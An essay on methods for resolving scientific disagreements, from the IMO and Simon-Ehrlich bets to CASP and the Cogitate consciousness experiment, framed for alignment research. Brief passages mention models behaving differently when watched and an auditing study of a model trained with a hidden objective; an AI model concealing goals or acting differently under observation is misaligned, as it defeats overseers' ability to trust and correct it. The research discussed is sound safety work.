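In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet.

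### How much the medal was worth

The Bayes factor for a gold medal is 0.16/0.08, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour. Forecasters often measure evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds, so the medal was at least one bit of evidence for him. If no AI had won gold, the factor in Christiano's favour would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, which is 0.13 bits. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would move to 67 percent for Yudkowsky after a gold medal, but only to 52 percent for Christiano without one.

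The payoffs were so uneven because both men thought gold unlikely, which also meant that neither could expect to learn much from the bet. By Yudkowsky's own numbers, he had a 16 percent chance of gaining one bit of evidence and an 84 percent chance of losing 0.13 bits, for an average gain of about 0.05 bits. Christiano could expect to gain 0.04 bits. Moving someone from ten-to-one against a view to ten-to-one in favour takes about 6.6 bits. For that, Yudkowsky would need seven independent wins like this one, or more than 130 such bets at his average gain. Christiano wrote that updates like these are slow and that a larger set of bets would have been better.

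Even one bit may be more evidence than the result provides. Christiano originally wrote that an observer who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much if he won. A commenter thought 1.05 times as much was closer, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano mostly agreed, and moved the advice to a footnote. The arithmetic correctly scores the two forecasts, but it scores their theories of AI only if the forecasts followed from those theories, which is less likely given that each man had thought about the olympiad for a few hours at most.

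Christiano's most useful step was to write down in advance how the result would change his mind. If an AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution) from 25 percent to about 40 percent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a very abrupt rise in AI's power) from 30 to 50 percent. He would change his mind somewhat less if the AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

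If a gold medal, which Christiano thought 8 percent likely, could raise his forecast for 2040 from 25 percent to 40, then the lack of one should have lowered it to about 24 percent, so he would have learned almost nothing by winning.

### The quarrel over the deadline

Yudkowsky had originally assigned his 16 percent probability to the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. A model finished in October 2025 that could solve the July contest's problems would have met Yudkowsky's condition but not Christiano's.

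The difference seemed minor in 2022, but it mattered to people wagering play money on Manifold's prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In early 2025, traders argued over whether a new OpenAI model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Some thought it should if it had never seen them. Others replied that a model built after a contest might have trained on the answers, and Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest would count. Another trader complained that the two men's wordings made it unclear how the market would resolve. Yudkowsky had told someone who asked about such cases that he expected to work them out with Christiano.

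Shortly before the contest, with the market at 45 percent, Christiano posted a long list of rules. An AI had to keep to the students' time limits and would get no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. Christiano also said he would have given 10 percent rather than 8 if the deadline had been the end of the year. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, "we just weren't predicting the same event". With the looser wording, the Bayes factor would have been 1.6 and Yudkowsky's win worth 0.68 bits, so the difference in wording was worth about a third of a bit.

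The models won in July, which satisfied both versions. Christiano was lucky to avoid a dispute, because he wrote the detailed rules more than three years after the bet and had to interpret his own terms. Bettors can avoid this risk by writing detailed rules when they make the bet and naming an arbiter.

### An unusually easy contest

Two weeks after the announcements, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about progress in AI. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, giving the hardest a 50. A typical contest has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the models solved the five problems rated from 5 to 25 and failed to solve the sixth, rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

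In May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30, and in 2024 an earlier system had solved one rated 40. Solving the five easier problems therefore showed no new ability, and failing on the sixth ruled out only extremely fast progress. Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, because they had one chance to submit each proof and made no logical errors in the five they completed.

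Commenters had warned Christiano about this in 2022. One, a former olympiad medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, pointed out that in some years a specialised program could reach gold without solving a hard problem. The bet therefore depended partly on which problems the organisers picked. With a more typical set, the same models might have fallen short in 2025 and Christiano would have won.

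However, Epoch AI was comparing the models with what others could do that spring, while the bet was about expectations in early 2022. Christiano then gave a bronze or silver medal only about a 20 percent chance. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, and he keeps his bit, but it is hard to say what it is evidence for. One commenter on the bet had lost track of which views of AI had produced the disagreement. The Riemann proof, 16 months after the contest, made it much clearer how far AI has come in mathematics.

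### Metal prices and the choice of decade

A much older bet shows how one result can gain an undeserved reputation. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to exhaust natural resources and drive up their prices. The economist Julian Simon expected high prices to encourage people to find new supplies and substitutes, which would bring prices down. In 1980 Simon invited Ehrlich to pick any raw materials and bet on their prices.

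Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put $200 on each. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), the loser would pay the change in the metals' total inflation-adjusted value between September 1980 and September 1990. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, calculated who would have won the bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 60 of the 98, and the 1980s were among the 15 worst periods for him. Our World in Data scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and found a roughly even split. Yet it sides with Simon about the long run, because prices have hardly changed since 1900 even though the world now mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel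 each year.

Simon could therefore be right about resources and still have little better than an even chance of winning. Suppose, purely for illustration, that his theory gave a 45 percent chance that the metals would get cheaper over ten years, and Ehrlich's gave 20 percent. The Bayes factor would be 2.25, about the same as for the olympiad bet. Simon's original challenge was about prices "in the long run", and recessions, wars and cartels can easily hide a trend over ten years. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that prices were the wrong measure anyway, because they show how scarce one resource is compared with others, not how much is left.

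The two sides never agreed on a rematch. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet that 15 trends would get worse between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide levels, Asian air pollution and the gap between rich and poor. Simon declined because he considered these trends too loosely connected to human welfare.

Ehrlich changed his mind about part of the dispute. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), written by a friend after Ehrlich's death in March, reports that he admitted he hadn't known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets lower commodity prices. He still worried about things without a market price, such as a stable climate. This narrowed the disagreement, though he also had decades of other evidence to learn from. Meanwhile, many commentators cite the bet as proof that environmentalists are wrong about scarcity in general.

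### A case of wine

In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that science would find the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. They largely forgot about the bet until a journalist reminded them in 2018. According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), Koch conceded after an experiment comparing two leading theories did not clearly support either. They then renewed the bet for another 25 years.

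Koch conceded, so nobody needed an arbiter to decide whether neuroscientists had met the deadline. But Chalmers is best known for arguing that explaining what the brain does would still not explain why experience accompanies it. Koch could have won without weakening that argument, and his loss doesn't show that the search for a brain mechanism is hopeless. Like the olympiad bet, this one was about when something would happen, which is easier to specify in a bet than why it happens.

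Alignment researchers could design more informative bets than these. Suppose a theorist gives a 70 percent chance that a measured difference between a model's behaviour when watched and unwatched will be larger in the next model, and an experimenter gives 30 percent. Whoever is right gains 1.2 bits, and each expects to gain about 0.5 bits, ten times what Yudkowsky could expect from the olympiad bet. They could repeat the bet for each new model to get several results soon, though these would not be fully independent if the models were similar. They would still need to agree on why the measurement matters.

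### Predicting protein structures blind

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Experimenters can determine the shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, but this may take months or years, so biologists spent decades trying to calculate it from the amino acid sequence. Many teams announced methods that worked on proteins whose shapes were known. It was hard to tell whether these methods could predict unknown shapes, since their designers had already seen the answers.

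In 1994, John Moult and other biologists started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest in predicting protein shapes that is held every two years. Laboratories provide the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have not yet published, and teams have a few weeks at most to submit predicted shapes. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing which team made each prediction.

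The main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a team places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom. A prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent of its amino acids within those distances would score about 84. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results.

The best team's median score on the hardest proteins was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program raised it to nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on these proteins and 92 overall, and Moult said the problem was in some sense solved. Researchers who had spent their careers on other methods accepted this, because the organisers had established the test long before and no team could have known the answers.

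The 2020 contest settled whether a program could predict the shapes of most single proteins from their sequences. It didn't settle how a chain folds into its shape, or how well programs could handle groups of proteins that bind together, which later contests tested. A physicist who wanted to understand folding could accept AlphaFold's score and still consider the main question open. Alignment theorists might react the same way to a program that predicts how models behave without explaining why.

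A blind contest also needs existing answers that contestants can't see. No such answers exist for questions about future superintelligence, but researchers can create some for present models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could not inspect the model's internals or training data, failed. Theorists and experimenters could both enter contests like this, though the organisers would have to guess what kind of hidden objective a dangerous system might have.

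### What medical panels achieved

Outsiders can also judge evidence that already exists. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) created its Consensus Development Program in 1977 in response to concern about how well some medical procedures worked, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The NIH Consensus Development Program*. A conference usually lasted two or three days. Experts presented evidence in public to a panel from outside the government, and the panel then wrote a statement on how safe and effective a treatment was. Markle and Chubin's *Consensus Development in Biomedicine* reports that staff compared the process to a court, in which the conference questions were the charge and the speakers provided the evidence.

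These statements had little effect on doctors. Kanouse, Brook and colleagues evaluated the programme for the research organisation RAND in *Changing Medical Practice Through Technology Assessment* (1989). Researchers in a related study reviewed the records of 2,770 patients at ten hospitals in Washington State to see whether care matched 12 recommendations by four panels on subjects such as breast cancer surgery and caesarean births. They compared the two years before each conference with up to two years afterwards. The conferences were moderately successful in reaching the right doctors, but mostly failed to change what those doctors did. Randomised trials sometimes had little measurable effect on practice either, so weak panels may not fully explain this.

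A panel might settle a scientific dispute even if doctors ignore it. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that NIH panels seldom did this, because they tended to meet after researchers had resolved the controversy. Wilde's review *Miriam Solomon's Making Medical Knowledge* explains that later panels received a report on the evidence that seemed to determine their conclusions in advance. Other philosophers dispute Solomon's low opinion of the conferences. *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public* takes a middle position and proposes studying past conferences to find out whether the public forum affected the recommendations. The NIH has since ended the programme.

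A panel of this kind could help a regulator who must act on a company's risk report but can't judge its technical argument alone. It would be less useful to theorists and experimenters, who disagree about what counts as evidence. That disagreement would carry over to who should sit on the panel, just as the sceptics doubted experts chosen by the other side to judge a solution to alignment.

### Workshops that end in a plan

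The Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference runs a programme that asks opponents to plan research together before anyone commits to an experiment. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 15 teams over four years. Each team proposes a controversy, and the organisers publish the proposal for comment. The team then holds a public workshop of three or four hours, starting with a debate and then discussing experiments that might distinguish the theories. It should keep meeting afterwards and publish a position paper about six months later.

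Teams often found that part of their dispute came from using a word such as "representation" or "generalization" in different ways. They usually had to go beyond agreeing on a definition and break the word down into more precise, measurable terms. For some teams, the dispute then largely disappeared. Others discovered that both sides opposed some third view. Regular discussions over months were much more valuable than a single long event, because people had time to think between meetings.

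Many of the problems came after the workshop. Some teams stalled because senior researchers had already enjoyed the debate and met new colleagues, and they didn't need another publication. Blohm and colleagues recommend putting a junior researcher in charge, setting deadlines and finding even a small amount of money. They also warn that a joint paper can become vague, or seem to commit every author to every sentence. Writing part of it as a dialogue lets readers see who believes what.

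These are the organisers' impressions of their own programme, so they are better evidence of how such groups work than of how often they succeed. Still, the format requires few resources and suits a field where people argue over words like "agent" and "goal". A theorist and an experimenter who split "goal" into separate measurable properties might find that they disagree about only one of them.

### Common ground between two AI forecasts

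In April 2025, two groups published opposing accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI automating its own development and rapidly surpassing people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did. That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

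Carlini drafted a statement from his conversations with the two groups, and they revised it until everyone accepted it. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement. Both sides think AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they define as systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that such systems would not be normal if they arrived within a decade. The three participants from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a laboratory could produce it without long experience in the real world.

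The statement clarified the dispute by placing the main difference at strong AGI. It didn't bring the two sides closer, and the AI as Normal Technology newsletter has explained why its authors find a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* hard to reach. A reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The statement doesn't identify that evidence, though its authors were working on measurements that might distinguish the two futures early.

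They made more progress on policy. Both sides want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that watch for companies secretly using AI to accelerate AI research. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

Some of the shared forecasts are worded so loosely that no outcome could prove them wrong. Asterisk's statement calls it "possible" that AI will match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and says none of the authors "would be that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight by the end of 2029. They made a firmer forecast about science, expecting that AI systems would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029.

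A year later Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast may still be technically correct, because Alpöge guided part of the work and some people would not call mathematics a science. But it already looks too cautious, even though both camps signed it. Sides that disagree about nearly everything else can still make the same mistake, so their agreement is only as reliable as the reasons for it.

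### Costs and results compared

| Format | Kind of dispute it suits | Cost | Best documented outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | Two people give different odds on an event with a date | Hours to agree on the rules, then years of waiting | The olympiad bet settled who had made the better forecast, for about one bit of evidence |
| Blind contest | Rival methods predict answers that an organiser can hide | Neutral assessors and a steady supply of unpublished answers | CASP settled in 2020 that a program could predict most single-protein structures |
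| Panel | Evidence exists, but the people who need it can't judge it | A conference of two or three days, plus preparation | NIH panels issued clear recommendations, but doctors' practice mostly stayed the same |
| Generative adversarial collaboration | The sides may be using words differently or misunderstanding each other | A half-day workshop and about six months of meetings and writing | Some neuroscience disputes largely disappeared once teams had agreed on terms |
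| Joint statement | The sides expect a similar near future or could support the same policies | A few days of discussion and several drafts | The authors of two opposed AI forecasts agreed on 11 points and clarified their main difference |

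## Testing abstract theories on terms their defenders accept

Bets and blind contests work when both sides will accept the result. A theory about idealised agents may never produce such a result, because its author can always reply that the system in the experiment was not the kind the theory describes. Consciousness science has the same problem, and is the closest precedent for testing such a theory in collaboration with its critics. Some of its leading theories have a mathematical core that nobody can test directly, so supporters add a claim about which part of the brain does what the mathematics describes, and test that instead. An agent foundations researcher would similarly have to add a claim about which trained networks meet the definition of an agent.

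Consciousness research needed tests that defenders of rival theories would accept. Bayne (2025), in *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, recalls that he and the neuroscientist Anil Seth listed 22 brain-based theories in 2022, and that a broader count two years later passed 200. Experiments did little to reduce the number. Mudrik (2025) cites a 2022 study that found an experiment's methods predict which theory it will support, regardless of its results.

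### Two theories of consciousness

According to global neuronal workspace theory, many specialised systems in the brain work at once without producing any experience. Information in one of them becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all the others. The broadcast begins with "ignition", a sudden burst of activity across distant regions, especially the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. In lecture slides, Dehaene (2026), the theory's leading defender, compares ignition to a phase transition and expects the activity to last at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. The broadcasting system is the core of the theory, and the claim about the prefrontal cortex is about where in the brain that system is located.

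Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, starts by listing properties that every experience seems to have, then works out what a physical system would need in order to have them. On this theory, a network is conscious to the extent that it influences itself as a whole, in a way that its separate parts could not. A quantity called phi measures this, but nobody can calculate phi for a human brain. Tononi and his colleagues expect it to be highest toward the back of the cortex, where neurons form dense, grid-like connections. They therefore predict that people could still see a face if their prefrontal cortex were inactive.

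### The Cogitate experiment

In 2018 a group of neuroscientists including Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts began planning an adversarial collaboration between the two camps, with funding from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Dehaene represented the workspace theory, and Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented integrated information theory. The theorists helped design the experiment and agreed on pass or fail criteria in advance. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

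The consortium tested 256 people with three methods. Magnetic resonance imaging of 120 people showed where brain activity occurred, and magnetic recordings from 102 others showed when. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. These electrodes measure both location and timing precisely, but only where surgeons have placed them. At least two laboratories used each method.

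Participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for particular targets, such as one face and one object. Letters didn't matter when those were the targets, so any brain activity they produced was less likely to come from doing the task. The pictures were large and clear, and a separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people had consciously seen them. A theorist therefore could not easily explain a missing brain signal by saying that participants had barely noticed the picture.

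Researchers who belonged to neither camp collected and analysed the data. For the two scanning methods, they developed their analysis on a third of the participants and ran the final tests on the rest. The separation between theorists and data was slightly incomplete. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* lists Boly among the principal investigators at the sites that recorded from implanted electrodes, although other people collected and analysed the recordings.

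### What each theory got right

The consortium weighted each prediction by how central it was to its theory and how well the available methods could test it.

| Prediction | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | At the back, with the prefrontal cortex adding nothing. Not critical. Passed | Also in the prefrontal cortex. Mixed: yes for the kind of picture, mostly no for its orientation |
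| How activity changes while a picture stays on screen | It continues at the back for as long as the picture lasts. Critical. Passed | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears. No second ignition |
| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts. Critical. Failed | Areas at the back with the prefrontal cortex, briefly. Critical. Failed |

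For the first prediction, the team trained a program to tell from brain recordings whether someone was looking at a face or an object, where guessing would be right half the time. With the implanted electrodes, the program was right more than 95 percent of the time using the back of the cortex and about 70 percent using the prefrontal cortex. Using the back of the cortex, it could also tell which way a face was turned. In the prefrontal cortex, only the magnetic recordings gave any sign of the face's direction. The program's accuracy with them was 35 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and the signal may have leaked from elsewhere. This prediction was not critical for integrated information theory because the theory is about a network's effects on itself, not about what an outsider can read from it.

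The test of the second prediction counted most against the workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the expected bursts at both the start and the end of a picture. The same analysis could detect that pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. Integrated information theory passed the test, but only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long the picture lasted. Information about which way a face was turned also faded there after half a second, though people could presumably still see which way it was turned.

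The third prediction concerned synchrony between brain areas. Brain signals rise and fall in cycles, and a signal's phase is its position in the cycle. On every trial, the team calculated the difference in phase between two areas. If θⱼ and θₖ are the differences on trials *j* and *k*, the agreed measure is the average of cos(θⱼ − θₖ) over all pairs of trials. It equals 1 if the two areas always keep the same difference, and is close to 0 if the difference varies at random. Neither theory's predicted pattern appeared on this measure. Using a second measure, added afterwards, the team found brief links with the prefrontal cortex that fitted the workspace theory, but an exploratory result cannot make up for the failure of a preregistered prediction.

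Ferrante and colleagues described their criteria as lenient, since a theory could often avoid failure with evidence for one feature of a picture. Each theory still missed a prediction that its own defenders had agreed was critical. The consortium declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### Keeping the core and changing the mechanism

Ferrante and colleagues admit that a theorist can respond to bad results by changing the proposed brain mechanism and keeping the mathematical or computational core. Tononi could attribute consciousness to a different network, or look for a different kind of synchrony, without changing the definition of phi. Dehaene could decide that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only some of what people see. Either change might be correct. The experiment could have refuted the theories' claims about the brain, but not the core of either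 theory.

Both camps used this freedom. Boly, Koch and Tononi accepted that the results did not support their prediction about synchrony, but doubted that the data could have supported it. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas it concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. This is a good objection, and the consortium itself had raised it. The three theorists also objected that the team had loosened its preregistered rule for choosing electrodes. This objection is weaker, because the team reported similar results when it kept only the active electrodes. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, and read the other results as support for their overall claim that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness.

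According to *No Support Beyond Reach* (Chis-Ciure, 2026), Dehaene instead took the burst of prefrontal activity after a picture's onset as confirmation of the workspace theory, and blamed the missing second burst and other failures on electrode placement and the coarse signal. He also questioned an assumption both sides had agreed to, that participants experienced each picture for its full duration. *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, a published reply from the workspace side, counts ignition between 200 and 800 milliseconds after onset as a successful prediction, although the preregistered window was 300 to 500 milliseconds.

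When a prediction succeeds, a theory's supporters credit the whole theory, and when one fails, they blame the electrodes, the frequency band or the statistical method. Chis-Ciure calls this pattern a "one-way evidential ratchet". Dehaene's commentary is an example. He wrote that the experiment could not test the mathematics of integrated information theory, but he did not add the same caveat about the core of his own theory when he claimed support for it.

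Everyone accepts that both theories failed the synchrony test as registered, but they still disagree about whether 12 electrodes could have shown the effect. A study with more electrodes in the right place could answer that, and another collaboration has been repeating the experiment in monkeys. On the scale used in earlier sections, the consortium clarified the dispute over synchrony but left the main dispute unmoved.

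### The pseudoscience letter and Kahneman's warning

The consortium presented its first results in New York in June 2023, where Koch conceded his bet with Chalmers. The consortium declared no winner, but according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), it could still claim progress. That September, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory with experimental support, and argued that the experiments had tested predictions only loosely connected to its central ideas. In 2025, critics further argued that the quantities researchers measure in practice differ from phi, so the theory's core claims remain unestablished. Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that the project had fallen into the conflicts it was meant to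 avoid.

The complaint about the core was fair, and the consortium had said much the same about both theories. The label was harder to justify, because Tononi's side had just agreed to a public test that its theory could fail, and the theory did fail on one critical prediction. Alignment theorists may notice this treatment, and they have good reason to keep to theorems if experimenters take a theorist's willingness to derive a shaky prediction as proof that the whole theory is empty.

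Kahneman had advised the consortium, and its members quoted him on stage in New York as saying that "no one changes their mind". The leading theorists did not change theirs. Oscar Ferrante, the paper's first author, told The Transmitter (2025) that this had not been the aim and that one project was not enough to do it. Like Kahneman, he put his hopes in the rest of the field, and he wanted doctoral students to start new projects from the results. But the *Nature* paper's stated aims included giving theorists the means to change their minds, so Ferrante's standard is easier to meet than the one his team published.

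### Several experiments, each centred on one theory

Another Templeton project, the INTREPID consortium, deals differently with theories that connect to experiments at different points. It compares integrated information theory with two theories in which the brain works by predicting its own sensory input. Active inference, led by Karl Friston, is a general mathematical account of how agents choose actions that reduce their uncertainty. Applied to consciousness, it implies that what a person experiences changes only when they choose where to look or what to attend to. According to neurorepresentationalism, led by Cyriel Pennartz, experience comes from combining inferences at many levels and across the senses. The theorists leading all three theories helped write *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025), a review that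 compares the theories before the results are in.

Cogitate looked for directly conflicting predictions from its two theories. INTREPID instead planned three main experiments, each centred on a claim that matters to one of its three theories. Defenders of the other two theories must still predict the result and state how confident they are. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) explain in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* that when a theory has few implications for an experiment, its defenders need auxiliary hypotheses to make a prediction, so they can reasonably state low confidence. The result then counts only slightly for or against their theory.

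Robinson and colleagues test active inference with a visual illusion in which a dot seems to vanish against a moving pattern. In one condition, participants look toward where the dot was. In the other, they keep their eyes still while the display moves, so that the same images reach the eye. Active inference strongly predicts that the dot will reappear sooner when people move their eyes. The other two theories more weakly predict a difference in the same direction or no difference. Finding no difference would therefore be strong evidence against active inference, but finding one would be weaker evidence for it over the other two theories.

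Even this experiment does not test the theory's full claim that experience never changes without active inference. Friston defines active inference so broadly that researchers probably could not switch it off without making a participant unconscious. The team therefore tests a weaker consequence, that experience changes more slowly when there is less active inference. A theorist who defines "agent" broadly enough to include nearly every system would have the same difficulty finding a non-agent for comparison.

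A second experiment tests a more central claim of Tononi's integrated information theory. Each eye has a blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves it, and the matching patch of the brain's visual map gets no direct input from that eye. According to the theory, the way space feels depends on how the neurons in this map are connected, so distances across the blind spot should look different, and perhaps shorter. Active inference predicts that people will judge these distances correctly on average, but less consistently. Neurorepresentationalism predicts a small distortion at most. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks, with 32 people in each, that test judgments of distance, circle size and the curvature of moving paths. Integrated information theory's prediction is risky because earlier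 studies found little or no distortion.

The blind-spot team expected results by the end of 2025, but INTREPID had published none by early December 2026. Robinson and colleagues ask readers to withhold judgement until all the experiments are finished and combined, because any single experiment will support or threaten one theory more than the others. That is sound advice, but it means one slow laboratory can delay the verdict. According to the University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test*, the Cogitate Consortium was already analysing a second large experiment when it published the first.

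### Scoring predictions by how confident they were

To combine results from such different experiments, INTREPID can use a method from Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023). *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration* proposes keeping a running account of the evidence instead of searching for one decisive experiment. Each theory's defenders assign a probability to every possible result, so every experiment yields a Bayes factor between any two theories. If the experiments are independent, the factors multiply. A bold, precise prediction greatly strengthens a theory if it comes true and greatly weakens it if it doesn't. Friston is the lead proponent of one of the theories INTREPID is scoring, but anyone can check the arithmetic once the theorists have published their probabilities.

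A theorist who doubts that a test is relevant can include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose a result has a probability of 80 percent under a theory and 30 percent under its rival. If the result occurs, the Bayes factor is 0.80/0.30, or 2.67, in the theory's favour. Now suppose the theorist thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the test is relevant to the theory, and that if it isn't, the result is as likely under the theory as under its rival. The theory's overall probability for the result falls to 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 55 percent, and the Bayes factor falls to 1.83.

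| | Test certainly engages the theory | 50 percent chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Theory's probability for the result | 80% | 55% |
| If the result occurs | 2.67 to 1 for the theory | 1.83 to 1 for the theory |
| If it does not occur | 3.5 to 1 for the rival | 1.56 to 1 for the rival |

If a theorist doubts that a test is relevant to the theory, a failure counts less against the theory, but a success also counts less in its favor. This is fair as long as the theorist states the doubt before seeing the result. Someone who is certain of the test's relevance after a success but doubtful after a failure would count the success as 2.67 to 1 evidence for the theory and the failure as only 1.56 to 1 evidence against it.

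Running several experiments helps much more if the doubts about them are independent. Suppose the theory fails three tests like the one in the example. If each test independently had a 50 percent chance of being relevant to the theory, the three factors multiply to about 3.8 to 1 for the rival. If instead the tests are either all relevant or all irrelevant, the combined factor is slightly less than 2 to 1. More failed tests could never push it past 2 to 1, because the theorist initially gave a 50 percent chance that none of them was relevant.

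Altair's doubt about present AI models applies to every experiment on them. If the models don't display agency at all, a hundred experiments are no more relevant than one. An alignment version of INTREPID would therefore need to test the theory on different kinds of subjects, such as language models, programs trained to play games, and animals or people. Otherwise, theorists and experimenters would first have to debate whether the theory applies to present models, and find evidence on that specific question.

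### Deciding in advance what a result can count against

The scoring method compares whole theories and doesn't show whether a success supports the mathematical core or only the claim about the brain. To address this, Chis-Ciure proposes the Reach Principle, under which a success can support a part of a theory only if the matching failure would have counted against that part or something at least as fundamental. For example, if a failure would have cast doubt only on the statistical method, a success supports only that method.

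The rule follows partly from the fact that each theory's probabilities for all the possible results must add up to 100 percent. In the invented example, the result had an 80 percent chance of appearing under the theory and a 20 percent chance of not appearing, compared with 30 and 70 percent under the rival. Because a theory that gains on one outcome must lose on another, no result could have raised confidence in the core unless another could have lowered it.

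Researchers would add a table to the preregistration stating, for every possible result, which part of the theory it counts for or against and what the theory's defenders have agreed to change. Cogitate's preregistration had pass and fail criteria but no such table. Chis-Ciure points out that if integrated information theory had passed the synchrony test, nothing on record would have stopped its supporters from claiming support for the whole theory. Researchers also can't settle how much of the theory a result supports by judging how important the prediction seems. One analysis ranked the synchrony prediction as the most central of the theory's claims about the brain, but an earlier one by the same lead author had judged all three Cogitate predictions quite peripheral.

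A Bayesian could object that blaming the auxiliary hypothesis is often rational. If a theorist is nearly sure of the core and unsure about the electrodes, a failure should mostly lower confidence in the electrodes. Chis-Ciure agrees, and the rule requires only that the theorist state beforehand some possible result that would count against the core, however slightly. A very small risk would satisfy this rule, so it has to be used with the Bayes factor, which measures how much a result affects the part of the theory identified in the table.

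Agent foundations researchers could fill in such a table for their own work. A theorist might predict that a model's behaviour becomes more consistent as it gets better at planning. If a failure would only show that the experimenters had measured consistency badly, then they would learn nothing about agency from a success, only that the measure works. The theorist may prefer not to test the core of the theory, in which case both sides know beforehand that the experiment only tests the measure.

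### Cost, the number of theories and revision after failure

Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, doubt that projects like these can choose between theories. Each project takes years, costs millions and compares only two or three theories, while the field has about two dozen. Even the 22 theories on Bayne's list form 231 possible pairs. The results of different projects are hard to weigh against one another, and defenders can revise a theory after it fails.

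Fewer experiments are needed than there are pairs of theories, because theories share claims. As Ferrante and colleagues note, the prefrontal results also challenge some rivals of the workspace theory that place conscious content in the prefrontal cortex. But a theory outside the experiment has no recorded prediction, so its supporters have even more freedom to explain the result away. The consortium also released all its data, which other researchers can use to test theories the experiment did not include.

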